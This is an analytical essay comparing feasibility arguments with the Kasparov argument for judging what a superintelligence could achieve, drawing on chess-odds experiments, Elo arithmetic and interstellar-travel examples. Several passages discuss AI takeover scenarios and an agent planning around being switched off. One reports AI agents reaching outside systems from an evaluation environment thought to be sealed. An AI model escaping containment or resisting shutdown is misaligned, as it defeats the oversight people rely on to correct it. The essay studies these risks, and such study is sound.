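# Judging What a Far More Capable Agent Could Do: Feasibility Arguments and the Kasparov Argument

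## The two arguments and how to state the claim they are about

Feasibility arguments and the Kasparov argument are two ways of judging what an agent far more capable than any human could do. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue a goal, such as a person, a company, an army or a computer program. Much of the recent writing on this concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that would outperform people at nearly all intellectual work.

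Suppose someone claims that a superintelligence would soon get a spacecraft to the nearest star. When asked how, they admit they don't know, but say that something so much smarter than its makers would find a way. A second person replies that this is physically impossible because nothing travels faster than light.

The first speaker relies on the Kasparov argument, the inference that a far more capable agent will reach its goal even though nobody can say what steps it will take. It is named after the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov, whom Eliezer Yudkowsky uses as the example in his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. An amateur playing Kasparov cannot predict his moves but can predict the winner. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with the chess program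 Stockfish 17. A person would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but predicting the result takes very little knowledge of chess.

The argument is appealing largely because people reason this way every day. A patient, for example, trusts a surgeon without knowing where the first cut will go. The argument also helps people avoid the common mistake of treating their own failure to think of a method as evidence that no method exists.

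The second speaker offers a feasibility argument, which argues from physical law, mathematics or engineering analysis that a feat can or cannot be done, whoever attempts it. Its attraction is that the person judging needs to know nothing about the agent. A forum post, *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (the abbreviations stand for narrow and general AI), argues that however clever a machine is, it needs power to act on the world, and that power has to come from the sun, the Earth or the Moon, as ours does. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* goes further, arguing that quantum theory and chaos make the universe unpredictable beyond a certain level of detail, so a growing intelligence would at some point stop getting better at prediction. It concludes that a runaway AI is therefore no danger.

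People who hold these two views seldom persuade each other. When asked for a method, the first speaker replies that they never expected to have one, because an amateur who could name Kasparov's moves would be Kasparov's equal. When told how brilliant the agent is, the second speaker replies that intelligence doesn't change the speed of light. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes an extreme version of each position. In one, superior intelligence solves every scientific and engineering problem almost at once. In the other, data and social factors already set the pace of progress, and more intelligence adds very little. Amodei rejects both and expects the truth to vary "by task and field", which is reasonable, but we still have to judge each particular claim.

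Part of the trouble is the word "can". In *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976), the philosopher David Lewis considered whether a time traveller could kill his own grandfather. He proposed that to say something can happen is to say that it is compatible with certain facts, and that context decides which ones. Given his larynx and nervous system, Lewis could speak Finnish, unlike an ape. But he couldn't speak it if we also count the fact that he had never learnt it. Either answer about Lewis is fine as long as the speaker keeps to one set of facts.

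In the quarrel over the star, the first speaker leaves the date, the budget and the state of technology open, and considers everything an ingenious agent might do with them. The second has heard "soon" and assumes a short deadline. Each may be right about the claim they have in mind.

Lewis's definition needs one change before we use it to judge feats. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, takes "compatible" to mean logically compatible, and points out that the definition then fails on Lewis's own examples. A man who never learnt Finnish might make the right sounds by luck, so there is no contradiction in supposing that he speaks it. We can meet this good objection by holding the laws of nature fixed along with the particular facts and, where ignorance is the only obstacle, asking how likely success is.

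### Five things to fix

People can judge a claim about what an agent could do when it specifies the agent, its starting position, its resources, the deadline, and who or what opposes it. The claim must also describe the result clearly enough that everyone would agree on whether it had happened. If any of the first five is left open, two honest people can reach opposite answers while agreeing on all the facts.

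**The agent.** Writers use "superintelligence" to mean very different things. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) mean something that obeys physical law but has arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or as much computing power and memory as one likes. Amodei means millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, a newsletter post from The Intrinsic Perspective, assumes an agent with a hundredfold advantage over people on every kind of problem they work on. Heninger and Johnson define their agent so generously because whatever it cannot do, the two weaker agents cannot do either. But showing that their agent could do something does not show that the weaker ones could.

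The **starting position** is the situation when the clock starts. The Intrinsic Perspective illustrates why it matters with StarCraft, a computer strategy game in which each side builds up an economy and an army. If the superintelligence began thirty seconds late, great human players would probably beat it consistently. This is an untested guess, but it shows how a detail that most claims leave out could decide the outcome.

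**Resources.** In the comments on the forum post about narrow and general AI, one commenter said that present-day Russia could easily conquer the whole Earth of the eleventh century, using tanks and, if necessary, nuclear weapons, even though both populations belong to the same species. Another replied that the example works only because Russia brings its entire economy, and that the result would be far less obvious if two hundred people arrived with modern knowledge and nothing else. Both commenters were talking about people from the twenty-first century, so their disagreement was about what those people would bring with them.

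**The deadline.** Cells and animals can only grow so fast, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Amodei therefore thinks a large project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot shorten. He adds that obstacles that cannot be overcome in a short period can often be overcome in a longer one. For example, particle physicists today lack the data to choose between their theories, and a superintelligence might do little better with the same data, but given time it could help build a bigger accelerator. Evidence against "cure cancer by next month" may therefore not count against "cure cancer within thirty years".

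**The opposition.** Unlike a disease, which can at most evolve resistance, people can read an opponent's plans and adapt to them. An essay on the blog Windows on Theory objects to picturing a struggle between humans and AIs as a game of chess, because outside the game humans can and will use every tool they have, including unplugging the opponent, which a chess player may not do.

Take a vague claim that circulates widely: "A superintelligence could take over the world." With the five things fixed, and with figures chosen only for illustration, it might read:

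> A single AI system is as good as the best human specialist in every field and fifty times as fast. It starts with one rented data centre, a million dollars and no robots. Within ten years it commands every national government, although those governments know from the first day what it is attempting and use every means they have to stop it.

This is close to the claim that The Intrinsic Perspective denies, in which a lone agent faces armies and nations. A reader of the newsletter replied with a different scenario, in which people find the machine's judgement so useful that they hand over one decision after another, until they depend on it as they now depend on electricity. In that version, the agent starts inside every ministry and meets almost no resistance. Both scenarios concern whether an AI could take over the world, but an argument against one may not apply to the other.

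A second reader objected that an AI would have no reason to want to control the world, since a safe niche takes less effort and carries fewer risks. That may be true, but the objection is about motive, while a claim about what an agent *could* do is about whether it would succeed if it tried.

### Possible, reachable, found

Once the claim is precise, it divides into three questions.

1. Is the result *possible*: does any physical process achieve it?
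2. Is it *reachable*: can the agent start such a process from its own position, with its resources, in the time allowed and against the opposition it faces?
3. Would it be *found*: would the agent discover the way and carry it out?

The claim holds only if all three answers are yes. Lewis's example of speaking Finnish shows how the questions differ. Human beings speak Finnish, so the feat is possible. Lewis's throat could produce every sound in the language, so speaking a fluent sentence was physically within his reach. He did not know which sounds to make, so he fails only the third question, while the ape fails the second.

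The Kasparov argument bears mainly on the third question, because knowing that an agent is very skilled is a reason to expect it to find a way if there is one. The first two questions hardly arise in chess, because strong players have beaten weak ones from the normal starting position countless times. Feasibility arguments bear on the first two. An appeal to a law of nature usually concerns what is possible, while an estimate of time, money or materials concerns what is reachable. When The Intrinsic Perspective maintains that some positions contain no path to victory "no matter how smart you are", it denies that victory is reachable from them.

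The division is slightly less clean than this suggests. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that an onlooker surprised by a stronger player's move learns that the rules had always allowed something the onlooker had not foreseen. So an agent's skill can be a reason to distrust one's own list of what is reachable, although it cannot expand what the rules permit.

Much depends on how much a "no" to either of the first two questions excludes. A *route* is one particular way of achieving a result, as the bus is one way of getting to the station. Ruling out a route does not rule out the result, because a traveller who misses the bus may still walk. The same difference separates two kinds of limit:

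- A *limit on the result* holds for every route: a sofa bigger than the living room will not fit into it, however the movers carry it.
- A *limit on a method* holds only for the procedure that somebody analysed: a sofa that will not go through the front door may still come in by the window.

People who argue about powerful agents often disagree about which kind of argument they are dealing with. The Conversation infers from the limits of weather forecasting that an AI could not outsmart people by planning around extremely accurate long-range forecasts. As stated, this rules out only one way of outsmarting people. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective, which uses the weather example in the same way, remarked that nobody needs next week's forecast for a plan that works in any weather.

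The quickest way to a "yes" on the first question is an *existence proof*, an actual case which shows that a kind of thing is possible. A neighbour's ripe tomatoes prove that tomatoes can grow in this street. One commenter on the forum post cited life as proof that molecular-scale machinery breaks no law of physics. An existence proof leaves the second question open, because someone with no garden and only a week still couldn't grow tomatoes.

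### The nearest star in four years

The spacecraft claim, stated precisely, is that some agent, however capable, could send a craft from Earth to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun, within four years by clocks on Earth, given unlimited money and materials and nobody in its way. Proxima Centauri is about 4.2 light-years away, so the craft would have to average at least 4.2 ÷ 4 = 1.05 times the speed of light. Amodei, who expects powerful AI to achieve a great deal, lists faster-than-light travel among the things that physical law rules out.

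So the answer to the first question is no, and the other two don't need answering. The limit applies to the result, whether the craft is a rocket or a sail pushed by lasers. Even a radio message sent on the first day would arrive more than two months late. An agent a thousand times as clever as the one in the claim would also fail, because there is no route for it to find.

The answer is also very sensitive to wording. Suppose the four years are years on board. A moving clock runs slow as measured from Earth, and for a craft that covers a distance *d* at a steady speed *v*, the time that passes on board is

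*t* = (*d*/*v*) × √(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. At 73 per cent of light speed the journey takes about 5.8 years by clocks on Earth and about 3.9 by the craft's own (leaving out the time it needs to speed up and slow down). The light barrier does not forbid that trip, although the energy and the engineering might still defeat it. Or keep Earth's clocks and allow fifty years. The required average drops to 8.4 per cent of light speed, and the objection that nothing travels faster than light no longer applies. Now the second and third questions carry all the weight: whether the agent could build and launch such a craft early enough, and whether it would work out how.

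No single law settles the fifty-year version, so anyone judging it has to start from a *prior*, the probability they give a claim before considering the detailed analysis of it. For example, a commuter whose train was late on three of the last ten mornings puts the chance of a delay at about three in ten before looking at the departure board.

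## What the Kasparov argument establishes and what it assumes

Someone who thinks a superintelligence could get a spacecraft to Proxima Centauri within fifty years will probably argue that an agent so far ahead of our best engineers would work out a design, but will seldom have one to offer. How much this argument should raise anyone's prior that the mission is feasible depends on why the same reasoning works so well in chess, and on whether those reasons also apply to spacecraft.

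### Predicting the winner without the moves

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what he expects to see when he believes that Kasparov is a better chess player than another grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to predict different moves for the two men. In any position, his best guess for either of them is the move that looks best to him.

The difference is in how he expects the game to end. He sorts the possible final positions into wins for Kasparov, wins for Mr. G, and draws (a resignation counts as a move that leads to a lost position). The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on the wins for Kasparov. That class of positions is enormous and vague, but his belief still has content because many final positions would refute it.

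Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he is sure they will arrive, and he would be just as sure if the friend lived in another district and every turn were different. Most forecasts also predict the steps that lead to the outcome. An astronomer finds where the planets will be by running a model of the solar system forward step by step. If a coin starts heads up and turns over every minute, we can calculate which side will be up at the hundredth minute without working through the earlier ones, but the same method also gives the answer for every minute in between.

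Yudkowsky says the model works only if the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan well enough to get him there, and knows the city well enough to drive in it. Yudkowsky does not need to know the streets himself.

These conditions are sensible, but the example also depends on facts Yudkowsky doesn't list. He says he needn't even know where in the city they start, which is true because roads join every house in an ordinary city to the airport, the car runs, and they have left in time. If the friend lived on an island and the last ferry had gone, Yudkowsky would miss his plane even though the friend's goals, planning and knowledge of the streets were as good as before.

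### Why the moves stay hidden

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge encountered the other half of the argument, that the moves are unpredictable, when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," according to Vinge's account, which is quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital.

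As with Stockfish, exact prediction takes equal skill. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns this into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

The argument supports only a modest conclusion. Yampolskiy rules out predicting a more capable agent's decisions "precisely and consistently", but allows that we might still do better than chance. For example, an amateur can often foresee a grandmaster's obvious recapture. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also limits the claim to domains too complicated for perfect play. A reader of that page objected that a person could predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov, by working through all its calculations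 on paper. That's right in principle, but the person would be acting as a very slow copy of Deep Blue's hardware, without using their own judgement of the position.

We expect Deep Blue to beat us at chess because we have evidence that it chooses good moves, not because we can't predict them. A thought experiment on Arbital shows this. On each turn, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. You are equally uncertain about both players' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably good for a reason you missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Since both players are equally unpredictable, being unable to tell what an agent would do is not enough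 to conclude that it would win.

### The premises, stated and unstated

The Kasparov argument rests on the six premises below. Yudkowsky states the first three, and the other three are implicit in the chess example.

1. The agent wants a certain result, and we know which.
2. It plans well enough to find a way to the result if there is one.
3. It knows the terrain, or can learn it in time.
4. It, or agents like it, have a record of results in this game or one much like it.
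5. Someone who plays well enough can win from the starting position, and we know this.
6. It faces an opponent who can make mistakes.

Therefore it will probably get the result, although we cannot say by what steps.

If we apply the argument to the fifty-year voyage instead of the chess game, we can assume the agent has the goal, because a claim about what an agent *could* do supposes that it tries. We can also assume it has great planning ability, but then we need to know how much the task demands. Driving to an airport demands little, but nobody knows how much a starship demands.

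It is harder to assume that the agent would know the terrain. The friend had driven those streets before, but nobody has flown between the stars at a twelfth of the speed of light. An agent might learn much of what it needs from telescopes and laboratories. However clever the agent is, though, a probe sent ahead to find out what dust does to a hull at that speed would need years to cover any useful distance.

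The record of results does more work in chess than people notice. Players have Elo ratings, numbers computed from their past games, and the expected score of a player whose opponent is rated *D* points higher is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Yudkowsky's story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) uses this to comic effect. Mr. Humman, a small-town player, believes he has reached a "top tier" in which nobody is really better than anybody else, and gives himself a 40 per cent chance against a visiting International Master. A young woman called Tessa points out that the master must be rated at least 2400, and that odds of 40 to 60 would require Humman to be rated 2330. Her arithmetic is right, since a gap of 70 points gives *E* ≈ 0.40.

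The formula applies to players who have never met because, as Tessa explains, someone who usually beats the person who usually beats you will usually beat you too. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, puts their own chance against the top player, Magnus Carlsen, at 1 in 24,000. Carlsen is rated 2853 and the program Stockfish 14 about 3549, though titotal warns that the estimates become crude when the rating gap is very large.

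We can also make predictions about matches that have never been played. The forum post *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's chess grandmasters jointly choosing one move a day against AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. The author would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. The bet looks sound because the game and its rules are unchanged and we know roughly how strong the players are.

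No such table exists for starships, so a defender of the argument has to use a track record from another field, and Tessa suggests some. Researchers once had to make a quantity of a protein and study it with X-rays to work out its shape, but AlphaFold 3 now predicts the shape from the sequence. When researchers had an AI model design viruses that infect bacteria, some of the designs worked at the first attempt. These successes at physical problems should make us more willing to believe that intelligence can replace some experiments. But AlphaFold's makers trained it on decades of measured protein structures, and there are no working starships to collect similar data from.

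That leaves the starting position, which in ordinary chess is known to be winnable. Suppose instead that Kasparov had only his king. A lone king cannot give checkmate, so he couldn't win on the board however well he played. How much he can overcome when he is missing only a piece or two is an empirical question. We don't know whether the agent's starting position in the voyage is winnable, and the Kasparov argument can't settle this because it assumes a winnable position.

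A little arithmetic shows what follows. In the terms of the three questions,

P(success) = P(reachable) × P(found, given that it is reachable).

A record of great skill can bring the last factor, the agent's chance of finding a way if one exists, close to 1. If the voyage has a 30 per cent chance of being reachable and the agent has a 99 per cent chance of finding any way there is, the product is just under 30 per cent. Making the agent a thousand times cleverer would add less than a third of a percentage point. In chess the first factor, the chance that the goal is reachable, is practically 1, so the result depends on the players' skill and we can ignore that factor.

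### Opponents make mistakes and nature does not

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. Most experts suspect that perfect play on both sides in chess would also end in a draw, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, Kasparov wins from the normal starting position only because his opponents make mistakes.

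An agent can win without being close to perfect. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish evaluates as winning because it is ahead in material. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, does no better on them. Stockfish still easily beats every human who plays it. The author concludes that an AI wouldn't have to be better than us at everything to take over the world. That is a fair conclusion about contests, because Stockfish only needs to make fewer and smaller mistakes than its human opponent.

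A physical task has no opponent. A swimmer who wins every race in her town has shown that she is faster than the other swimmers there, but not that she could swim the Atlantic. Similarly, an agent better than every human engineer would probably find a workable starship before they did if there is one to find, but its superiority doesn't show that there is. At 8.4 per cent of the speed of light, each kilogram of the craft has about 3 × 10¹⁴ joules of kinetic energy, roughly what a one-gigawatt power station produces in four days. Better engineering might waste less energy in getting the craft to that speed, but it can't reduce the kinetic energy each kilogram needs.

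Skill helps against nature, which, unlike a chess opponent, doesn't adapt to frustrate a plan. But to conclude that an agent is good enough to do a task, we need to know something about the task, not only that the agent is better than us.

Many claims mix the two kinds of problem. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he followed the Stockfish example by saying that he expected a smarter and uncaring entity to find "strategies and technologies that can kill us quickly and reliably". Chess is some guide to the strategies, because outwitting people is a contest. But the technologies have to work physically, and beating people at chess is no evidence that they would. The two parts therefore need separate judgments, and the judgment about strategies also has to account for each side's starting position.

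### Rich domains

Defenders of the Kasparov argument have a reply to the complaint that life isn't chess. Chess has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the real world leaves far more room for cleverness. They call a domain *rich*, relative to our own intelligence, if it meets two conditions:

- its strategies are too numerous and too irregular for us to search out all the best ones;
- the rules we know don't let us easily prove that a given outcome is out of reach.

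Tic-tac-toe as a pure game meets neither condition. Chess as a pure game is richer, and Go is richer than chess. Tic-tac-toe played by two people in a room is richer than Go as a pure game, because a player with a body can do more than mark squares. The human brain, the internet and the world as a whole are richer still, in that order.

A player determined to win a real game of chess could annoy, drug or shoot the opponent, swap the pieces while they look away, bribe the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Kasparov could win even with only a king if his opponent took money to resign. Proponents conclude that almost all real domains are rich, or may be for all we know, because most things in the world affect many others. They say that for any superintelligence that can do more than report which mathematical statements have proofs, we should assign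 at least a one-in-three probability that it has strategies we can't foresee.

Miles, a science communicator who explains AI safety, uses a version of the chess analogy based on Go. In Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), he says that he is guaranteed to lose to a program like AlphaGo, but only at Go. The program's domain is limited to the board, so its owners can switch it off or change its goal whenever they like. An agent whose domain is the real world can plan around being switched off, as AlphaGo plans around a threat on the board. *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (Byford and Miles, 2021) discusses general AI as a narrow AI whose domain is physical reality.

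Richness supports the claim that we cannot list all of the agent's options. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents under test had reached outside systems that July from an environment their evaluators believed was closed off. Blocking every way out we can think of does not show that there are no others. Miles considers this reason enough to avoid any safety plan that depends on outwitting a superintelligence. He argues that such a plan is very far from certain to succeed, not that it must fail, so he only needs to show that we cannot rule out the agent's success.

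A prediction that the agent *will* succeed also requires that at least one of the unlisted options works. Richness doesn't guarantee this, because its second condition is only that we have no easy proof of impossibility, and something can be impossible even if we can't prove it. For some two thousand years, geometers could neither divide every angle into three equal parts with straightedge and compass nor prove that it couldn't be done. They were in a rich domain by the definition above, yet in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists.

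Richness also depends on the goal. Much of chemistry is unexplored, but one argument Yampolskiy collects is that we know its rules well enough to say that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. An opposing argument on the same list is that people in the tenth century could not have foreseen what the twentieth would be able to do, so we have little reason to think we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. This should lower our confidence in any list of what is impossible. But a fair count of what later centuries achieved also has to include their failures. Some people in the tenth century wanted an elixir of eternal life, and a thousand years of progress did not produce one.

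Arbital suggests that a superintelligence's plans might look to us the way a sketch of an air conditioner would look to someone from the eleventh century. They wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. This example also calls for caution. A sketch of a perpetual-motion machine would have looked just as baffling, and we chose the air conditioner because we know that it works. Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, doubts whether achievements wholly beyond human understanding exist at all. AlphaZero's play is superhuman, but because it is still playing chess, people can watch its games and follow much of what it is doing.

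It isn't clear that a more complex domain favours the smarter side more. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of titotal's essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, one person argued that the "game of life" so far exceeds human ability that a small advantage in intelligence would probably decide it. Another replied that people act under great uncertainty in the real world, so an advantage shows only on average over a long time and might not matter in a single struggle for world domination. Both are guesses, but they show that "the world is more complicated than chess" can be used to argue for either conclusion.

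### Asking for a plan

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the argument to its most serious use in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (full title from Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The middle part of the book tells a detailed story of how superhuman AI might kill everyone, with a warning that the story is only an example and that nobody can know for sure (Astral Codex Ten, *Book Review*).

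Critics find this too convenient. If the authors give a plan, they can disown it when someone finds a flaw, and if they give none, nobody can test what they say. Yudkowsky's own essay strengthens this objection, because he insisted there that a belief about intelligence must rule out some outcomes. His belief about Kasparov does, and an afternoon of chess could refute it, but a belief about an agent that doesn't exist yet can't be tested that way.

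Miles, defending the argument on Clearer Thinking, also has a point. He is reluctant to describe what a dangerous AI would do because any strategy he picked would probably not be the best one available, and so not the one the AI would choose.

Critics can instead ask for evidence that the AI has some way to win, which is easier to provide than its actual plan. This could be an existence proof, a calculation showing that the energy and materials more than suffice, or a clumsy plan that works. Suppose an ordinary engineer produced a sound design for a fifty-year voyage that cost ten times too much. The superintelligence would surely build something else, so the design would be wrong as a forecast. But it would still show that the voyage is possible and that cost is the only obstacle. We could then apply the Kasparov argument to the cost, because a better engineer is good at finding savings.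 Miles's worry about naming the wrong strategy doesn't arise here, since nobody is asking which strategy the agent would choose.

Refuting one proposed plan does little to show that the agent couldn't achieve the result, because there may be several ways to achieve it. How much the number of ways raises the probability of success depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason.

### An argument that would prove anything

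One objection to the Kasparov argument is that it doesn't depend on the feat being judged. "It is far cleverer than we are, so it would find a way" applies to the fifty-year voyage, but it applies equally well to the four-year voyage, which would require the craft to travel faster than light. Since the argument supports both voyages equally, it can't be a good reason to believe that either is feasible.

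This objection is right about the short version of the argument that people use in conversation. It doesn't apply to the six-premise version, which requires a winnable starting position, because the four-year voyage doesn't have one. Careful users of the argument include this restriction. Byford and Miles, for example, write that the powerful general system delivers solutions to the goals people set it "if solutions exist". That clause fully answers the objection, but it also means that somebody has to find out whether solutions exist before the argument can yield a confident forecast.

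In *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Yudkowsky makes the same charge against his opponents. Humman argues that nothing could be truly smarter than a human, because intelligence doesn't fall on a single scale and reality is complicated. Tessa answers that any such argument would also show that a human can't be smarter than a squirrel. She is right, and her reply refutes many quick dismissals of superintelligence.

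Her reply doesn't answer a critic who accepts that the agent would be vastly smarter but asks whether the feat is feasible. The Intrinsic Perspective, for example, grants a hundredfold advantage but denies that every position has a winning path. Some readers of the story complained that Humman was a caricature, while others answered that real experts reason much as he does. Either way, he denies the agent's superiority, whereas a critic can accept it and still doubt that the voyage is feasible.

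Mr. Assi, the master in the story, concedes that Humman could surely teach him a great deal, but not about chess. The possibilities of chess are "not as wide as the Earth", he says, and in a universe that small one player can simply be better than another. It is therefore a further assumption that an agent could be better than everyone at everything in the wider world. Tessa defends this assumption by comparing a human brain, which runs on about twenty watts and has to fit through a mother's hips at birth, with a machine the size of a building. The comparison makes much greater intelligence plausible, but it doesn't establish how much such a machine could do with a given budget by a given date.

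### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Followers of the physicist David Deutsch raise a different objection. They argue that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable in principle, because anyone who could predict the content of a discovery would already have made it. So, they say, nobody can predict that an AI will achieve a feat that depends on knowledge that doesn't exist yet. They start from almost the same observation as Vinge, that predicting a thought amounts to having it, but reach the opposite conclusion about what we can expect.

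The usual reply is that we often predict an outcome without knowing its details. Kasparov has ideas at the board that nobody has had before, and we still know he will win. Readers can be confident that a favourite novelist's next book will be good without being able to write a page of it. The Deutschians answer that these cases involve small amounts of new knowledge in familiar fields. In the novelist's case, we know what sort of thing novelists do and have read the earlier books.

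Both sides are partly right, depending on whether people have made similar discoveries before. When the missing knowledge resembles knowledge that people have often found, such as a strong move in a new position, we can use past successes to estimate how often to expect another. When it would be of a new kind, we have no past successes to count, and because we can't describe the discovery, we can't say how likely it is. But the objection gives no reason to think that the discovery *won't* come. Deutsch holds that anything the laws of physics allow can be achieved with the right knowledge, so his followers can hardly treat our ignorance as a barrier to the agent.

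### "I can see no way, so there is none"

Late in Yudkowsky's story, Tessa asks Humman whether an International Master might have some insight into chess that he lacks. "I can't think of any," he says. Humman treats the limits of his own imagination as limits on the game, which is the opposite of the error of inferring success from cleverness alone.

In 1989 Kasparov himself told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him, but Deep Blue won a match against him in 1997. People who worked on computer chess had made better predictions. At a computer chess tournament in 1982, predictions of when a program would become world champion ranged from five years to never, but the most common view was that it would happen by 2000 or soon after.

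Failing to see a way is still evidence. How strong it is depends on how likely we would have been to miss a way if there were one. Let *p* be the probability we gave to there being a way before we looked, and *m* the probability that our search would miss it. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that there is a way falls to

*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* = 0.5, a failed search that had a 90 per cent chance of missing an existing way lowers the probability only to 47 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of missing it, the probability falls to 9 per cent. In tic-tac-toe we can check every line of play, so *m* is zero and failing to find a win proves that there isn't one. In a rich domain *m* is always above zero, and it can be close to 1 for someone who has looked briefly or lacks the training to recognise an answer. If someone who has never studied spacecraft propulsion thinks for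 an evening and finds no way to make the fifty-year voyage, their estimate of whether it can be done should barely change.

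## How large a handicap skill can overcome: the evidence from chess

Nobody can repeat the fifty-year voyage from different starting positions to see how large a disadvantage skill can overcome, but chess players can do something close to this. When one player is much stronger than the other, they often play at odds, meaning the stronger player starts without a knight, a rook or a queen. Removing the piece worsens that player's starting position without changing either player's skill. Games at odds therefore test a premise we can take for granted in ordinary chess, that someone who plays well enough can win from the agent's starting position.

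### An amateur against Stockfish

In 2023 titotal played a series of such games against Stockfish 14 and described them in *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* Titotal has a rating of about 1100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, against about 3549 for the program. The gap is 2,449 points, so from the normal starting position titotal's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(2449/400)) ≈ 1 / (1 + 10^6.12) ≈ 1 in 1.3 million.

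Titotal suspected that the real chance was even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program. The chance was much higher when Stockfish started with fewer pieces.

| Stockfish starts without | Games | Titotal's win rate | Equivalent rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| a queen | 10 | about 90% | about 3900 |
| two bishops | 4 | about 50% | about 3549 |
| a rook | about 50 | about 2% | about 2750 |

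The equivalent rating is the rating a player would need to get the same score against Stockfish playing with all its pieces. For a 90 per cent score, the Elo formula gives 3549 + 400 × log₁₀(0.9/0.1), or about 3930. An extra queen was therefore worth about 2,800 points to titotal, far more than the rating gap between titotal and Carlsen. These figures are rough. Four games is a very small sample, and a 2 per cent score at rook odds would correspond to about 2870, not 2750. Titotal lost every game at knight odds.

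At queen odds, titotal tried to avoid gross blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. Players usually count a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, so titotal began with 39 points to 30. Once all the bishops and knights had been exchanged, the count was 27 to 18. This increased the lead from 30 to 50 per cent and left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with.

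The extra rook helped much less because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game. In the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on level terms, and had usually lost most of the lead by the time the rook could come into play.

The value of an extra piece also rises with the skill of the player who has it. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, puts an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for a player near International Master level (the title below grandmaster), about 600 for a player rated 1800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. Small children lose pieces so often that an extra one at the start hardly matters. Titotal's father could start without his queen and still win most games against his child, but Stockfish couldn't do the same against the adult.

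Titotal meant the experiment as a reply to Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and concluded that "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". By that reasoning Stockfish should beat an amateur at queen odds, but it lost nine games out of ten. Titotal concludes that no intelligence can overcome a large enough imbalance of resources, and adds that a less intelligent AI under human control might therefore be able to defeat a much more intelligent one that had escaped that control.

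### A king and eight pawns

Erik Hoel reaches a similar conclusion through a thought experiment in The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines playing chess against a superintelligence that has only its king and pawns. Hoel says that although he is not well practised at chess, he could exchange piece for piece until nothing was left to defend the king. He calls this a no-win scenario for the superintelligence.

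Hoel has a good explanation of why people overlook such cases. We learn what intelligence is worth mostly from comparisons where everything else is equal, such as two chess players with the same sixteen pieces, and then we expect it to be worth as much when everything else is very unequal. Hoel then imagines a StarCraft game in which the superintelligence has a single worker and its human opponent has bases across the whole map. He thinks a lone agent trying to conquer the real world would be in the same position as that superintelligence.

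Hoel is surely right about the king and pawns, which have 8 points of material against 39. But this extreme example doesn't settle the cases between a bare row of pawns and a full set of pieces, where most disputed claims fall. His comparison of the lone agent to the single worker is an assertion about the starting position, for which he gives little evidence. One reader pointed out how much depends on the word "consistently" in his claim that nobody can consistently conquer the world. Genghis Khan and Alexander conquered large parts of it, although both were born princes and began with a great deal.

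### Engines built to play from behind

Stockfish is an odd choice for testing how large a handicap skill can overcome. A commenter on *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* explains that its developers accept a change only after testing it in games Stockfish plays against itself. This selects for strength against an equal opponent. Some of titotal's readers objected in 2023 that a program designed to trick weaker players might do far better when giving odds, and over the next two years a group of volunteers built one.

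The volunteers started from Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that for the first year they used only a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as the weaker player. They then trained networks for particular handicaps, using between 100,000 and 500,000 games in which Leela, a piece down, played networks that imitate human players. In February 2025 they added a new kind of search.

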